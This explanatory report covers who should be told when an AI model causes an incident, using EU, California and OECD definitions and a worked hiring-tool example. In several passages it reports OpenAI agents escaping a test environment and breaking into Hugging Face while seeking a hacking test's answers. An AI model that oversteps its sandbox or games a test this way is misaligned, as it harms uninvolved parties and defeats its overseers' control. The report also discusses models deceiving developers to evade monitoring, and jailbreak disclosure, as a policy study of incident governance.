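# Who is told when an AI model causes an incident: sharing reports across the AI value chain

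## Incidents, the AI value chain and the parties who might be told

A foundation model is an AI model that one company trains for many kinds of task and that other companies build into their own products. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on foundation models, as do customer service lines, coding assistants and programs that sort job applications, which often don't name the model they use. When a model causes a problem, the organisation that notices may be unable to fix it, and the one that could fix it may not be told. The people harmed may never have dealt with either organisation.

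AI incident sharing means passing information about an incident from whoever holds it to someone else, such as a supplier, a customer, a regulator, a competitor, the person harmed or the public. Laws and company policies often call these recipients "third parties", meaning anyone outside the organisation that holds the information, but each narrows the term differently. The practice is new. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the main frameworks and found that they disagree about what an incident is, how to classify and monitor incidents, and what a report should contain. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries, treats the choice of who submits and who receives reports as one of seven basic design decisions.

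In a hypothetical case, an employer screens job applications with a hiring tool. The company that sells the tool built it on a general chatbot platform, which licenses its model from a developer through a cloud host. The developer updates the model, and the tool starts rejecting qualified applicants. Nothing crashes, and the employer's recruiters just get a somewhat different list of names each morning.

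### Which failures count as incidents

The broadest official definition comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, human rights and other legal protections (including labour and intellectual property rights), property, communities or the environment. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, financial loss counts as harm to property, and an incident can arise from deliberate misuse as well as from malfunction. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) keeps the same wording and sets out 29 criteria for describing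 an incident.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Perset and Aranda class near misses as "AI hazards", a term that covers anything that could plausibly lead to an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, instead accepts "near harm" events as incidents, as Sidhu and colleagues point out. A dangerous fault that a developer catches an hour before release is therefore an incident under the database's definition but a hazard under Perset and Aranda's.

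The laws use narrower categories. In the EU's AI Act, *Article 3*, as the European Commission publishes it, defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

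The AI Act's definition of a serious incident excludes near misses. Its item on fundamental rights lacks the word "serious", so read literally it would cover a great many small violations. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would limit reporting under this item to infringements that significantly interfere with Charter rights on a large scale.

The EU definition also refers to an AI *system*, which is roughly a product, and does not mention the model inside it. The Act has a separate reporting duty for the most powerful general-purpose models, and the Commission explains elsewhere what "serious incident" means under that duty. In practice, it can be unclear which incidents the rules cover. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Bastians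 and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Act made this event reportable but may not cover future ones.

California went for something rarer and larger. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually known by its bill number, SB 53, is about catastrophe. Its "critical safety incident", which New York's RAISE Act has since adopted, comes in four kinds, as Sidhu and colleagues set them out:

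- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

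The deception item requires no harm, so California's law covers some events that the EU's definition misses. The bar for the other items is very high. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a plain-language guide, gives the threshold for a catastrophic risk as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, autonomous crime or loss of control. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, harm from a model combined with other software is also excluded if the model did not materially contribute to it. This exclusion matters when a model is built into someone else's product.

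The hiring tool's failure meets some of these definitions but not others. Under the OECD's definition, it has probably caused an incident whoever the rejected applicants are, since losing a job one should have got is a financial harm. Whether the EU category applies depends on who is rejected. If the applicants have nothing in common, it probably does not apply. If the tool has begun to turn away women, it very likely does, because the European Commission gives a nearly identical example, a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender. California's category does not apply in either case. If the hiring-tool company had caught the change in a test, before any real applicant lost out, the OECD would call it a hazard, and neither law would have a term for it.

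So the choice of definition determines whether anyone has anything to report. But to find out whether the tool is turning away women, somebody has to combine records of who applied, whom the tool rejected and when the model changed, and different companies hold those records. The companies therefore have to share some information before anyone can tell whether the law requires them to share it.

### The value chain, and what each party can see

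The AI value chain is the series of parties involved in bringing a model into use. "Upstream" means towards the suppliers of the model and its ingredients, and "downstream" means towards the people who use the product.

Data and tool suppliers are furthest upstream and provide text, images, labelled examples and software for training. The developer trains the foundation model. A cloud host runs it on rented computers and often sells access to it, as Amazon, Microsoft and Google do. A system provider builds a product on the model and offers it under its own name. The hiring case has two system providers, the chatbot platform and the hiring-tool company, which builds on it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the product in its own work, here the employer. The users are the people who operate the product, here the recruiters.

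The EU AI Act defines only some of the parties in the AI value chain. Article 3 uses "provider" for both the developer of a model and the maker of a product, which can be confusing, and "downstream provider" for a company that integrates a model into a system. It also defines importers and distributors, who bring a system to market, and deployers, a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. None of the 68 definitions in the Act as passed in 2024 is for a data supplier or a cloud host.

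Four groups outside the chain might also be told. Affected parties are those whom an incident harms or exposes, such as the rejected applicants, whether or not they have a contract with anyone in the chain. Rival developers train competing models and may have the same fault without knowing it. Authorities include the EU's AI Office, the national market surveillance bodies that police products in the EU, and California's Office of Emergency Services. Independent researchers study failures across many systems.

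The public mostly learns of incidents from the press. The OECD runs a monitor built on media coverage, which supplied the data for its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026). The AI Incident Database also takes submissions from anyone, and Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 new entries from May through July 2026. Neither the monitor nor the database helps much with a fault that nobody has noticed.

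In the hiring case the view from each position might look like this.

| Party | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | What it sold to the developer | How the developer used it; any hiring result |
| Developer | What changed in the update; its own test scores before and after | Which applicants were qualified; often, that anyone uses the model for hiring |
| Cloud host | Which version ran, when, and for which customer | Whether the answers were any good |
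| Chatbot platform | Its own settings; complaints from all the companies that build on it | Why the developer changed the model; what employers did with the output |
| Hiring-tool company | A shift in scores across many employers from a certain date | Whether the cause lies in the platform or the model |
| Employer and its recruiters | The job's requirements; the shortlist | Other employers' results; in practice, most of the discarded applications |
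| Rejected applicant | Their own qualifications and a refusal | Other applicants; perhaps even that software made the decision |

An employer can miss its screening tool's mistakes, even though it would seem best placed to notice them, because it buys the tool so that staff need not read every application. To explain how a system can cause harm indirectly, the European Commission describes a hiring organisation that follows up only the applications that passed the automated check. Its staff would not see the applications that the tool wrongly rejected.

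The hiring-tool company has the best statistical view, but it still has to check whether the cause is its own instructions to the model, the platform's settings, or the model itself. A one-line notice from the developer, such as "we updated the model on the 4th, and it now penalizes career gaps more heavily," would save the company weeks. But the developer may have no reason to think that career gaps matter to anyone until it receives a complaint.

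Sidhu and colleagues argue that no single actor can see every possible sign of harm, because the signs are scattered across partner companies, cloud providers and the makers of downstream applications. They cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A model that gives bad hiring advice but otherwise works normally would presumably set off fewer alarms than a failing service. Sidhu and colleagues add that when the effects are spread thinly over many people, providers and deployers may be unable to detect an incident, so discovery depends on reports from the people affected. A job applicant with one rejection letter and no one to compare it with would have difficulty recognizing that there was anything to report.

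### Sharing, reporting and responding

Sharing and reporting differ in ways that affect who is told about an incident, though people use the words interchangeably. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief the Frontier Model Forum published in May, separates three activities by their timing, direction, purpose and actors. The Forum is an industry body whose listed members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They have had an agreement to share certain safety information since 2025.

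*Information sharing* is ongoing and usually voluntary. Companies, researchers and governments exchange knowledge to learn and to prevent further failures. In the hiring case, developers might share tests that detect when an update has changed how a model judges people.

*Incident reporting* starts with a defined event and has a deadline. The report goes one way, typically from a company to an authority and normally because a law requires it, so that the authority knows what is happening and can exercise oversight. If the tool is turning away women, a notice from the hiring-tool company to a market surveillance authority would be an example.

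*Incident response* happens in real time, once someone has identified the problem, to contain and repair the damage. It involves internal teams and affected parties, and the direction of communication depends on the circumstances. Here it would mean going back to the old version of the model and looking again at the discarded applications.

The brief argues that near misses and other early warnings should generally be shared voluntarily, because an overly broad reporting duty would make serious cases harder to spot and companies wary of sharing information. The argument has some merit, but the Frontier Model Forum's members are the companies that a wider duty would cover. In slides for a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, the Forum noted that it plays no part in mandatory reporting.

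A bigger limitation for this report is that the scheme has no entry for companies that license a model and build on it. The chatbot platform might count as "industry" under sharing, or as an "affected party" under response. The hiring-tool company most needs a plain warning from its supplier, but such a warning fits none of the three very well.

### Four directions

A report can go to an authority, which may order a correction or warn others but usually knows only what the reporting company chose or was required to include.

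Reports of an incident can go up the chain. An applicant complains to the employer, the employer to the hiring-tool company, and so on through the platform and the cloud host to the developer. These reports mostly describe symptoms. Each company tends to have a contract only with its immediate neighbours, so a complaint has to be passed on four or five times, and any company may decide that the fault is its own or too small to report.

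Information about an incident can go down the chain to explain the cause and warn others, including what changed, when it changed and what to check. One developer may supply many platforms, and each platform many products, so a single notice can concern thousands of employers who have never heard of each other. Job applicants are not party to any contract in the chain, so a warning reaches them only if the employer or someone else decides to pass it on.

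The developer can also report the incident to its rivals. Another company may have bought the same data or made a similar change in training, and its model may be rejecting the same people for the same reason. A warning would let that company check its model before its own customers complained, but it would also reveal something about how the developer trains its models.

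## Arguments about which parties need incident information

Suppose the developer in the hiring case finds that, since the update, its model has marked people down for gaps in their work history. The developer now has to decide whom to tell. People can easily agree that it should tell "relevant third parties" without agreeing on who those are. Relevance could depend on a contract with the developer, exposure to the harm, the ability to limit the harm, or a role named in law, and each criterion gives a different list of parties.

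### Four tests of relevance

The easiest test for deciding whom to inform is whether a party has a contract with the developer. The developer already has a contact at each of these parties who is responsible for responding, and usually has confidentiality terms with them, so it can send a warning the same day without publishing anything. This works well for the cloud host, and for the chatbot platform if it licenses the model directly from the developer. EU law also leaves part of what suppliers must tell each other to written agreements. But the hiring-tool company's contract is with the platform, so it learns of the fault only if the platform forwards the warning.

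Contracts also don't help when the victim is a bystander. When OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out many-step tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they were looking for the answers to a hacking test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) calls Hugging Face "an uninvolved third party". OpenAI could not have identified it as the victim from a list of customers.

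If relevance means exposure to harm, Hugging Face and the rejected applicants are the most relevant parties. They bear the loss, and some applicants may have a legal claim or still be able to get the job. But the developer can't name the applicants, because the employers hold the applications. The group of people who may be harmed also has no clear boundary, since it could include anyone with a career gap who has applied for a job through any product that uses the model. And some of the parties who most need the information aren't harmed. The cloud host, for example, loses nothing when the tool rejects a good candidate, but it may be able to restore the old version.

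Arnold and Llerena favour something close to the third test, the ability to act. Writing about reports to governments, they argue that information is "only as valuable as the actions it informs". If a report stays in a state agency with little authority, society bears the burden of producing it and gets little benefit, so they object to state laws that restrict agencies from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) applies a similar idea to companies. It recommends that incident plans set out handoffs between model developers, platform providers and deployers, and that someone have clear authority to take disruptive steps, such as disabling an affected application.

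Some evidence suggests that reports often reach people who do nothing with them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which only a small fraction of reported AI incidents led to an observable response. Companies may fix things quietly, so the true fraction is probably higher. The remedies the paper lists include channels for alerting implementers, vendors and regulators to critical vulnerabilities.

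In the hiring case, a test based on the ability to act means telling the hiring-tool company, which can return to the earlier version and warn employers even though it has no contract with the developer. The test gives less reason to tell an applicant after the job has gone to someone else. She can't repair the tool, and perhaps she can no longer limit the harm, but most people would think someone owes her an explanation. Applying the test also requires the developer to judge who could act, when it may not know that the hiring tool exists.

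When the law assigns recipients by role, the party reporting an incident doesn't have to judge who needs to know. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that under the EU's AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system must first inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities. An employer that discovers its hiring tool is turning away women can follow this order. The paper recommends changing the order so that the provider and the authority are told at the same time, which would remove the provider's head start. It also recommends matching each recipient's access to its role.

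Relying on legal roles fails when someone doesn't have one. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which sorts incidents by the AI Act's definitions, has a separate code for personal use because private users aren't deployers. If an applicant uses a chatbot at home to polish her CV and it invents a qualification, there is no deployer to start the chain of notices. Relying on legal roles also leaves out events that the law doesn't cover. Arnold and Llerena think that the incident reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois arguably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in.

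The ability to act on incident information seems the best starting point for choosing recipients, because it ties the choice to what each recipient would do. People who have been harmed need to be included separately, since they may be owed an answer even when they can do nothing with it. Contracts and legal roles are poor guides to who needs to know, but a contract establishes whom to contact and a duty of confidentiality, and a law gives a reluctant company a reason to report.

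### The hiring case, recipient by recipient

The table below assumes that the developer has found the fault and is deciding whom to tell. The times are estimates for this case and do not come from any law.

| Recipient | What it could do with the report | Detail it needs | How soon | Tests it meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Offer the old version again; forward the notice to customers | Version number, date of the change | Hours | Contract, ability to act |
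| Chatbot platform | Switch back; warn the companies that build on it | Version, date, what the model now does differently | Same day | Ability to act; perhaps contract and law |
| Hiring-tool company | Switch back; score the affected applications again; warn employers | The same, plus a test that shows the fault | Same day | Ability to act; law in the EU |
| Employer | Hold offers; have staff read the discarded applications | Dates, and which applicants to look for | Before the next offer goes out | Ability to act; law in the EU |
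| Rejected applicant | Ask for a second look; complain; seek advice | That software was involved, the dates, whom to contact | Before the vacancy closes, if possible | Harm |
| Market surveillance authority | Look for the fault in other products; order a correction | Products affected, number of people, evidence of discrimination | Days, if a protected group is affected | Law, ability to act |
| Data supplier | Check what it sold; tell other buyers | Which data the developer suspects | Weeks | Contract; ability to act if the data is to blame |
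| Rival developer | Test its own model | A test, and some idea of the cause | Weeks | Ability to act |
| Outside researcher | Check whether the repair worked; compare models | A test, sample outputs | Weeks or months | Ability to act, weakly |

Almost none of the parties in the table need to know how the developer trains its models. The platform, the hiring-tool company and the employer need to know what the model does differently and when the change began. Only the data supplier and the rivals need a hint about the cause, and they can wait longest for it. The cause is also what the developer would most like to keep private, so it could send the urgent warnings first and argue later about how much sensitive detail to share.

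Delivering the warning is the harder problem. The developer can probably write to the cloud host and the platform, but it has never heard of some of the companies that need the warning within a day. It would have to write a notice that others can forward unchanged, with a line such as "please pass this to anyone who uses the model to rank or select people". The cloud host and the platform would then need to treat forwarding as part of their job.

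### Why a developer might tell nobody

A company may know who needs incident information but have no reason to share it. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) describes incident sharing as "a classic collective action problem". A developer that shares its incidents suffers reputational harm, and it can't trust its competitors to share theirs.

In a hypothetical example, one of five developers has an incident. If it disclosed the incident, it would lose 5 units, mostly through legal exposure and damage to its reputation. Each of its four rivals would gain 2, because it could look for the same fault before its own customers found it. The rivals would gain 8 in total, leaving the group better off by 3, but the developer with the incident keeps quiet because it would bear the whole loss.

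Suppose each of the five firms has one incident. If they all disclose, each loses 5 and gains 8, for a net gain of 3. But a firm that receives the others' reports without disclosing its own keeps the full 8. Whatever the others do, a firm is 5 better off not disclosing. If every firm reasons this way, no firm discloses, so they all get nothing.

Avin and colleagues suggest that incident sharing could become a legal requirement and that, until then, developers could disclose anonymously to a trusted third party. In the example, if the firm loses 1 instead of 5 by disclosing anonymously, the group's gain from one report rises to 7. Reporting still isn't worthwhile for the firm unless it also cares about the outcome for others or gets something in return. A legal duty works if the firm expects to lose more than 5 by staying silent, which depends on both the penalty and the chance of being caught.

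The example leaves out the customers. A rival gets the warning free, whereas the chatbot platform pays the developer (directly or through the host), can switch to another developer, and can ask for a contract that requires notice of incidents. Warning a customer is embarrassing for the developer, but letting the customer discover the fault alone may be worse. The collective action argument therefore explains silence towards rivals and people with no bargaining power, such as applicants, better than it explains silence towards companies that build on the model.

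The figure of 2 for each rival also assumes that rivals use a warning only to make their own models safer. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) mathematically models what happens if they use it to compete. A laboratory has verified evidence that its AI has a dangerous capability. Its one rival can't see whether the laboratory has also made a technical advance that the rival would want to catch up with. A public warning lets outsiders defend themselves, for instance by patching software. But advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, so the warning also suggests progress, and the rival may make its next investment sooner. Advanced laboratories lose more when that happens, so they stay silent more often.

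The rival knows this and gives the hint less weight. It speeds up only if it thinks the laboratory is likely enough to be advanced. If it sped up after every warning, so many advanced laboratories would stop issuing warnings that the remaining ones would not be worth reacting to. In a wide range of cases, the rival therefore speeds up after some warnings and not others.

In Ding's equations, a subsidy that doubles the number of warnings can quadruple the number of times rivals speed up. Suppose that 60% of laboratories with such evidence are advanced and that the rival's threshold is 50%. An advanced laboratory loses 4 if a rival speeds up, and a less advanced one loses 2. The cost of preparing a warning is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. If giving a warning is worth 2 to the laboratory, then out of every 100 laboratories with evidence, 12 warn and rivals speed up 3 times.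 If a subsidy raises the value of warning to 4, then 24 warn and rivals speed up 12 times. Half the laboratories that warn are advanced in both cases, so a regulator who studied only the published warnings would see no sign that rivals were speeding up more often.

Ding also shows that if a laboratory's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would hurt both firms, voluntary warnings lower the overall risk of that accident, even though they sometimes spur the rival on. Adding a narrower confidential channel can sharply reduce the chance that any given public warning spurs the rival on. Ding's model includes only one rival. It also concerns dangerous capabilities, so it applies better to a newly discovered hacking ability than to a fault in how an AI system reads CVs, which reveals little to competitors about who is ahead. But it gives a reason to choose recipients carefully, because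 a public notice reaches both the people who can defend against a danger and those who might race towards it.

### Different information for governments, rivals and experts

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes separating these audiences by sorting what a developer knows into three categories. *Development and deployment* covers training data, computing power, training methods and where the model is in use, and only governments would receive it. *Risks and harms* covers test results, dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses. *Mitigations* covers safeguards and internal procedures, including cases where those procedures failed. Governments, other developers and independent experts would receive the second and third categories.

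An incident report to a rival would describe the hazardous use the developer observed, but leave out the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data. Reports to developers and experts could also be anonymous, while governments would usually see the developer's name. Kolt and colleagues admit that readers may be able to guess the developer from the tests it ran. Safety information and commercially sensitive information also overlap, because a good technique for making a model follow instructions is both a safeguard and a commercial advantage.

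They also set conditions for recipients. A government body should be able to keep secrets, understand the reports, and act impartially, and it should have the resources and authority to respond. Different agencies might receive different reports, with those on hacking going to a cybersecurity agency. The outside experts, from universities and civil society, need deep knowledge of a relevant field, skill at spotting how systems fail, and very good information security. In return for access, they advise governments on what developers should report.

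Under a reciprocity condition, rival developers receive information only if they contribute some. In the five-firm example, a firm that shares nothing now gets 0, so it no longer benefits from staying silent, while a firm that joins the four others gives up 5 and gets 8. But joining is worthwhile only if at least three others have joined, since two would provide just 4. Every firm might sensibly wait for the rest, and the scheme would never start. Kolt and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest that developers commit in advance, perhaps with an upfront payment refunded in stages as long as they take part in good faith.

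Companies that build on the model have almost no role in this arrangement, so the hiring-tool company would not receive the report about the hiring tool. These companies come up mainly because developers are supposed to tell governments about the model's current and expected applications.

One explanation is that Kolt and colleagues are mostly concerned with severe risks to public safety, and their worked examples are about cyberattacks and biological weapons. If a model turns out to be good at designing pathogens, only a few officials, specialists and fellow developers should be told. Telling every company with an account would be reckless, because secrecy is much harder to keep among ten thousand recipients than among a dozen. The reciprocity rule also excludes builders, because developers get access by sharing knowledge about developing models, which a company that only licenses a model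 doesn't have.

Neither reason applies very well to the career-gap fault. A warning about it would do little to help an attacker, and the hiring-tool company doesn't need the secret details. The developer could put "the model now ranks people with career gaps lower" under risks and harms, and the change in training that caused it under development. The existing split between these sections would keep the developer's secrets from its customers about as well as it keeps them from its rivals. Kolt and colleagues could add a fourth group of recipients for faults of this kind, with a limit on reports about dangerous capabilities, without changing much else.

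### What the companies that build on a model know

These companies also have something to contribute. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) divide the information that appears after a model's release into three types and ask who usually holds each.

*Integration and usage information* shows which applications and industries use a model and how heavily, and usually comes from model hosts. *Application usage information* shows what people do with a product, and usually comes from the application's developer. *Impact and incident information* covers effects on people, including near misses, and can come from incident reports, surveys of the people affected, or statistics such as employment figures. One company may hold several types. For example, OpenAI develops and hosts the model behind ChatGPT and provides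 the application, whereas Microsoft hosts a model that Mistral developed.

Stein and colleagues argue that the value comes from linking the types of information, and one of their examples resembles the hiring case. Usage monitoring might show that many companies rely on the same few AI systems to screen CVs. A bias in one of those systems would affect the same kind of applicant at many companies. No single party in the chain could see that pattern, so someone has to combine what the different parties know.

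One proposal is for governments to collect data on how AI models are used, such as usage by industry and the intended purpose of requests, since governments can compel companies to answer. Its proponents acknowledge that users expect privacy and that the data could show competitors where the gaps in the market are. Their argument concerns reports to governments, but it also undermines the case for leaving developers out of an exchange of incident reports. A developer that wants to know how its model fails in hiring needs the hiring-tool company's records at least as much as that company needs the developer's.

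In practice, parties tend not to share this information. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a progress report by Pratt and Tanjaya for the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes the obstacles each party faces. Model providers may lack data on how people use the products. Application developers have the data, but privacy rules and competition may prevent them from sharing it. Researchers and policymakers need a complete picture but may have no access. Pratt and Tanjaya write that without agreed responsibilities, the result is often "finger-pointing". They suggest that application deployers may be well placed to collect usage information and model providers to combine and share it. This seems sensible where the provider still has some connection to the product.

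### Models whose users nobody can list

The developer of an open-weight model may have no connection to its users. Anyone can download the published weights and run them on machines that the developer cannot see. The developer therefore has no list of users to notify and no way to withdraw the copies.

How much this matters depends on where the copy runs. Stein and colleagues point out that when a cloud company hosts an open-weight model, it still processes the usage data. That company could forward a warning. When people run the model on their own hardware, the hosts are small and scattered. If the hiring-tool company had downloaded the model and run it on its own servers, the developer would not know that the company existed.

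The ability to act is still the right test here, but the developer can't name everyone who meets it. It can send a warning directly (*push*) only to parties whose addresses it has. For everyone else, it has to publish a notice, for instance on the model's download page, and hope they check it (*pull*). A public notice works reasonably well for the career-gap fault but badly for a flaw that attackers could use, because they may check the page more often than the hiring-tool company does.

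Open weights do remove one source of trouble, because a downloaded model doesn't change until its user installs a new version. The hiring-tool company would have known the installation date, so when the scores shifted it would have had a good idea where to look.

Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that incident reporting should span the whole deployment supply chain, because the developers of open-weight models have difficulty observing incidents. They were responding in October to New York's RAISE Act, which puts its duties on the developers of the largest models. In one of their examples, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it moves between devices. If someone released such a worm, the owners of infected machines would probably notice before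 the model's developer did.

Matias and Zhang are right about who would see the problem first, but getting useful reports from those people would be harder. A small company that runs a downloaded model is unlikely to have anyone whose job is to report incidents, and Matias and Zhang note that there are no standards for AI incidents that it could follow when writing a report. They recommend developing such standards, along with infrastructure that makes reporting easier. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the growing volume of reports could already overload regulators. Extending the duty to report along the chain would add to that volume, and several companies might describe the same fault without realising it.

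Another way to get reports about models that nobody monitors is to ask the AI agents that deal with them. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose tools that would let both agents and people collect information about incidents and file reports. They reason that the company running one agent can't see what that agent does to another. If agent A sends agent B a malicious instruction, the damage occurs on B's side. When A runs on somebody's own computer, no intermediary can monitor it, so the only report may come from B or its user.

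The same idea might help in the hiring case. Suppose thousands of job-seekers let the same AI agent send their applications. Each sees only their own rejections, but the company that runs the agent could see that people with career gaps stopped getting interviews from a certain date. It could report this without help from the employers, the hiring-tool company or the developer.

Reports of this kind would have gaps because the affected agent sees what happened to it but not why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that understanding an agent's failure can require sensitive records such as its written reasoning and browser history, which the party that ran the agent would normally hold. If the offending agent is anonymous, there may be nobody to ask for these records. Agents are also good at writing convincing false reports, and Chan and colleagues worry that attackers could flood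 a reporting system to distract regulators from real incidents. They suggest tying reports to verified identities and filtering out spurious ones.

They leave open which organisation should respond when the agent that caused the harm was running on someone's own machine. The model's developer might be able to fix the fault in the next version, but can't stop the copy already running. The machine's owner can stop it, but may have started it on purpose.

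## Arguments for limiting disclosure, and the replies

A developer that wants to report an incident and knows whom to tell may still have good reasons to withhold some information. Most of these reasons apply only to some recipients. For example, the career-gap fault in the hiring case is of little use to attackers, but many lawyers could be interested in using it in lawsuits.

### Attackers can read a warning too

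A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets a model to ignore its safety training. If an incident report includes the wording, anyone who reads it can use the jailbreak until the developer fixes the problem. Telling the public or all account holders is the riskiest choice, because the developer can't tell which of them are attackers. Sharing the exact wording with rival developers is less risky, and they may need it because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others.

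Software companies usually handle such flaws through staged disclosure. Whoever finds the flaw tells the maker privately, the maker prepares a fix, and the details come out later. People who learn of the flaw early accept an embargo, which is a promise to keep quiet until an agreed date. A deadline gives the maker more reason to hurry. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives the maker 90 days and publishes the details if there is still no fix.

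On the first day, a developer that learns of a jailbreak could tell the companies that build on its model that a flaw exists, how serious it is and what to do in the meantime, such as switching off a feature. It would give the jailbreak's wording only to the few organisations that can test for the flaw or block it, because the risk of a leak rises sharply with the number of recipients. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the wording, the chance of a leak is 11% with a dozen recipients and 95% with 300.

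An embargo is meant to last until a fix arrives, but for an open-weight model one may never arrive. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) points out that the filters a company runs around its own model don't constrain downloaded copies, and that users can cheaply train away a model's refusals. Publishing the flaw may therefore never become safe. If so, the embargo becomes permanent, and someone other than the developer should periodically check that it is still justified.

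Secrecy also does little good once attackers know about the flaw. Ben Colman, who runs a deepfake-detection company, argued in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that when companies hide security problems, only the hackers know about them. A developer that sees people using a jailbreak has a much weaker case for delaying disclosure than one that found it in its own tests.

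### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. If the developer emailed its rivals details of the training change that caused the career-gap fault, it would lose an advantage and perhaps trade-secret protection. Telling customers is less risky, though many also buy from rivals. Reports to governments can reach competitors through public-records requests.

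Industry groups raise the trade-secret objection against disclosure duties in general. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, said that a federal bill's audits and data-sharing requirements could put trade secrets at risk. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action replied that doing without the bill's outside verifiers would be the greater risk. Those requirements are much more intrusive than an incident notice, since an auditor may need to see how a company trains its models.

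An incident notice can usually leave out the cause of a fault, but sometimes the symptom reveals it. If a model starts reproducing articles from one publisher's archive, rivals can infer from a notice describing the problem that the training data included those articles.

Confidentiality agreements are the standard remedy, but they can obstruct the investigation of an incident. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a closed meeting of 36 experts in December 2025. It reports that confidentiality clauses typically stop companies in the value chain from seeing each other's data, so nobody can trace whether a fault came from the base model, later training, the way a company built the model into its product, or the setting in which people used it.

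In the hiring case, the chatbot platform might receive a useful notice from the developer but have a contract that forbids forwarding it. Companies could exempt safety notices from their confidentiality clauses, but they would have to negotiate this before anything went wrong. The Future Society recommends that legislators void non-disclosure agreements when companies use them to stop people from reporting AI hazards to authorities. This would protect an employee who goes to a regulator, but it wouldn't get the warning to the hiring-tool company.

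It also recommends a trusted intermediary that passes reports on in anonymous or combined form, as similar bodies do in cybersecurity. Rivals might still guess whose failure a report describes, as Kolt and colleagues concede about anonymous reports.

### The people in the logs

The best evidence of what a model did is often the record of the conversation. That record may mention somebody's illness, debts or immigration status, or describe relatives who never used the product. Publishing it is the worst case, but sharing it with even one recipient can cause harm, especially if that recipient already knows something about the person.

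Removing a person's name from a report may not conceal their identity. Suppose the hiring-tool company shares a rejected application that omits the name but still describes a nurse who spent four years caring for a parent and applied on 3 March. Of the employer's 400 applicants, perhaps 30 have a career gap like this, three of those are nurses, and one of the three applied that day. Anyone with the employer's list of applicants can identify her. Reporting only totals can also reveal information about individuals. If one report counts 40 rejected applicants with career gaps by Monday and the next counts 41 by Tuesday, a reader who knows that only one such person applied on Tuesday learns that she was rejected. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data despite both kinds of protection.

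Developers have a similar problem when they try to catch *distillation*, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. Just Security relays a list of data that US developers could usefully exchange, including account indicators, network origins and hashed prompts. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, so two companies can check whether they received the same prompt without revealing its text to each other. But anyone who guesses the prompt can confirm the guess by computing its hash, so hashing protects a long personal message much better than a short, common question.

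Nobody outside the employer and its supplier needs the real applications to investigate the career-gap fault, because the hiring-tool company can send invented pairs of CVs that are identical except for a gap. This works whenever a fault can be reproduced on demand, but not when the harm builds up over weeks of conversation with one person, because an investigator then has to understand that particular conversation. A company could let an independent investigator read the records on the company's own computers, although the investigator would then depend on the company to show everything relevant.

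The Future Society suggests that in cases of self-harm or suicide, the public can demand the release of chat histories so that corporate secrecy does not prevent accountability. But publishing a dead person's conversations might hurt the family. It would be better to give the chat history to the user, or to the family after a death, and let them decide who else sees it. A company should not be able to cite a user's privacy as a reason to withhold the chat history from that user.

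### Lawsuits and investigations

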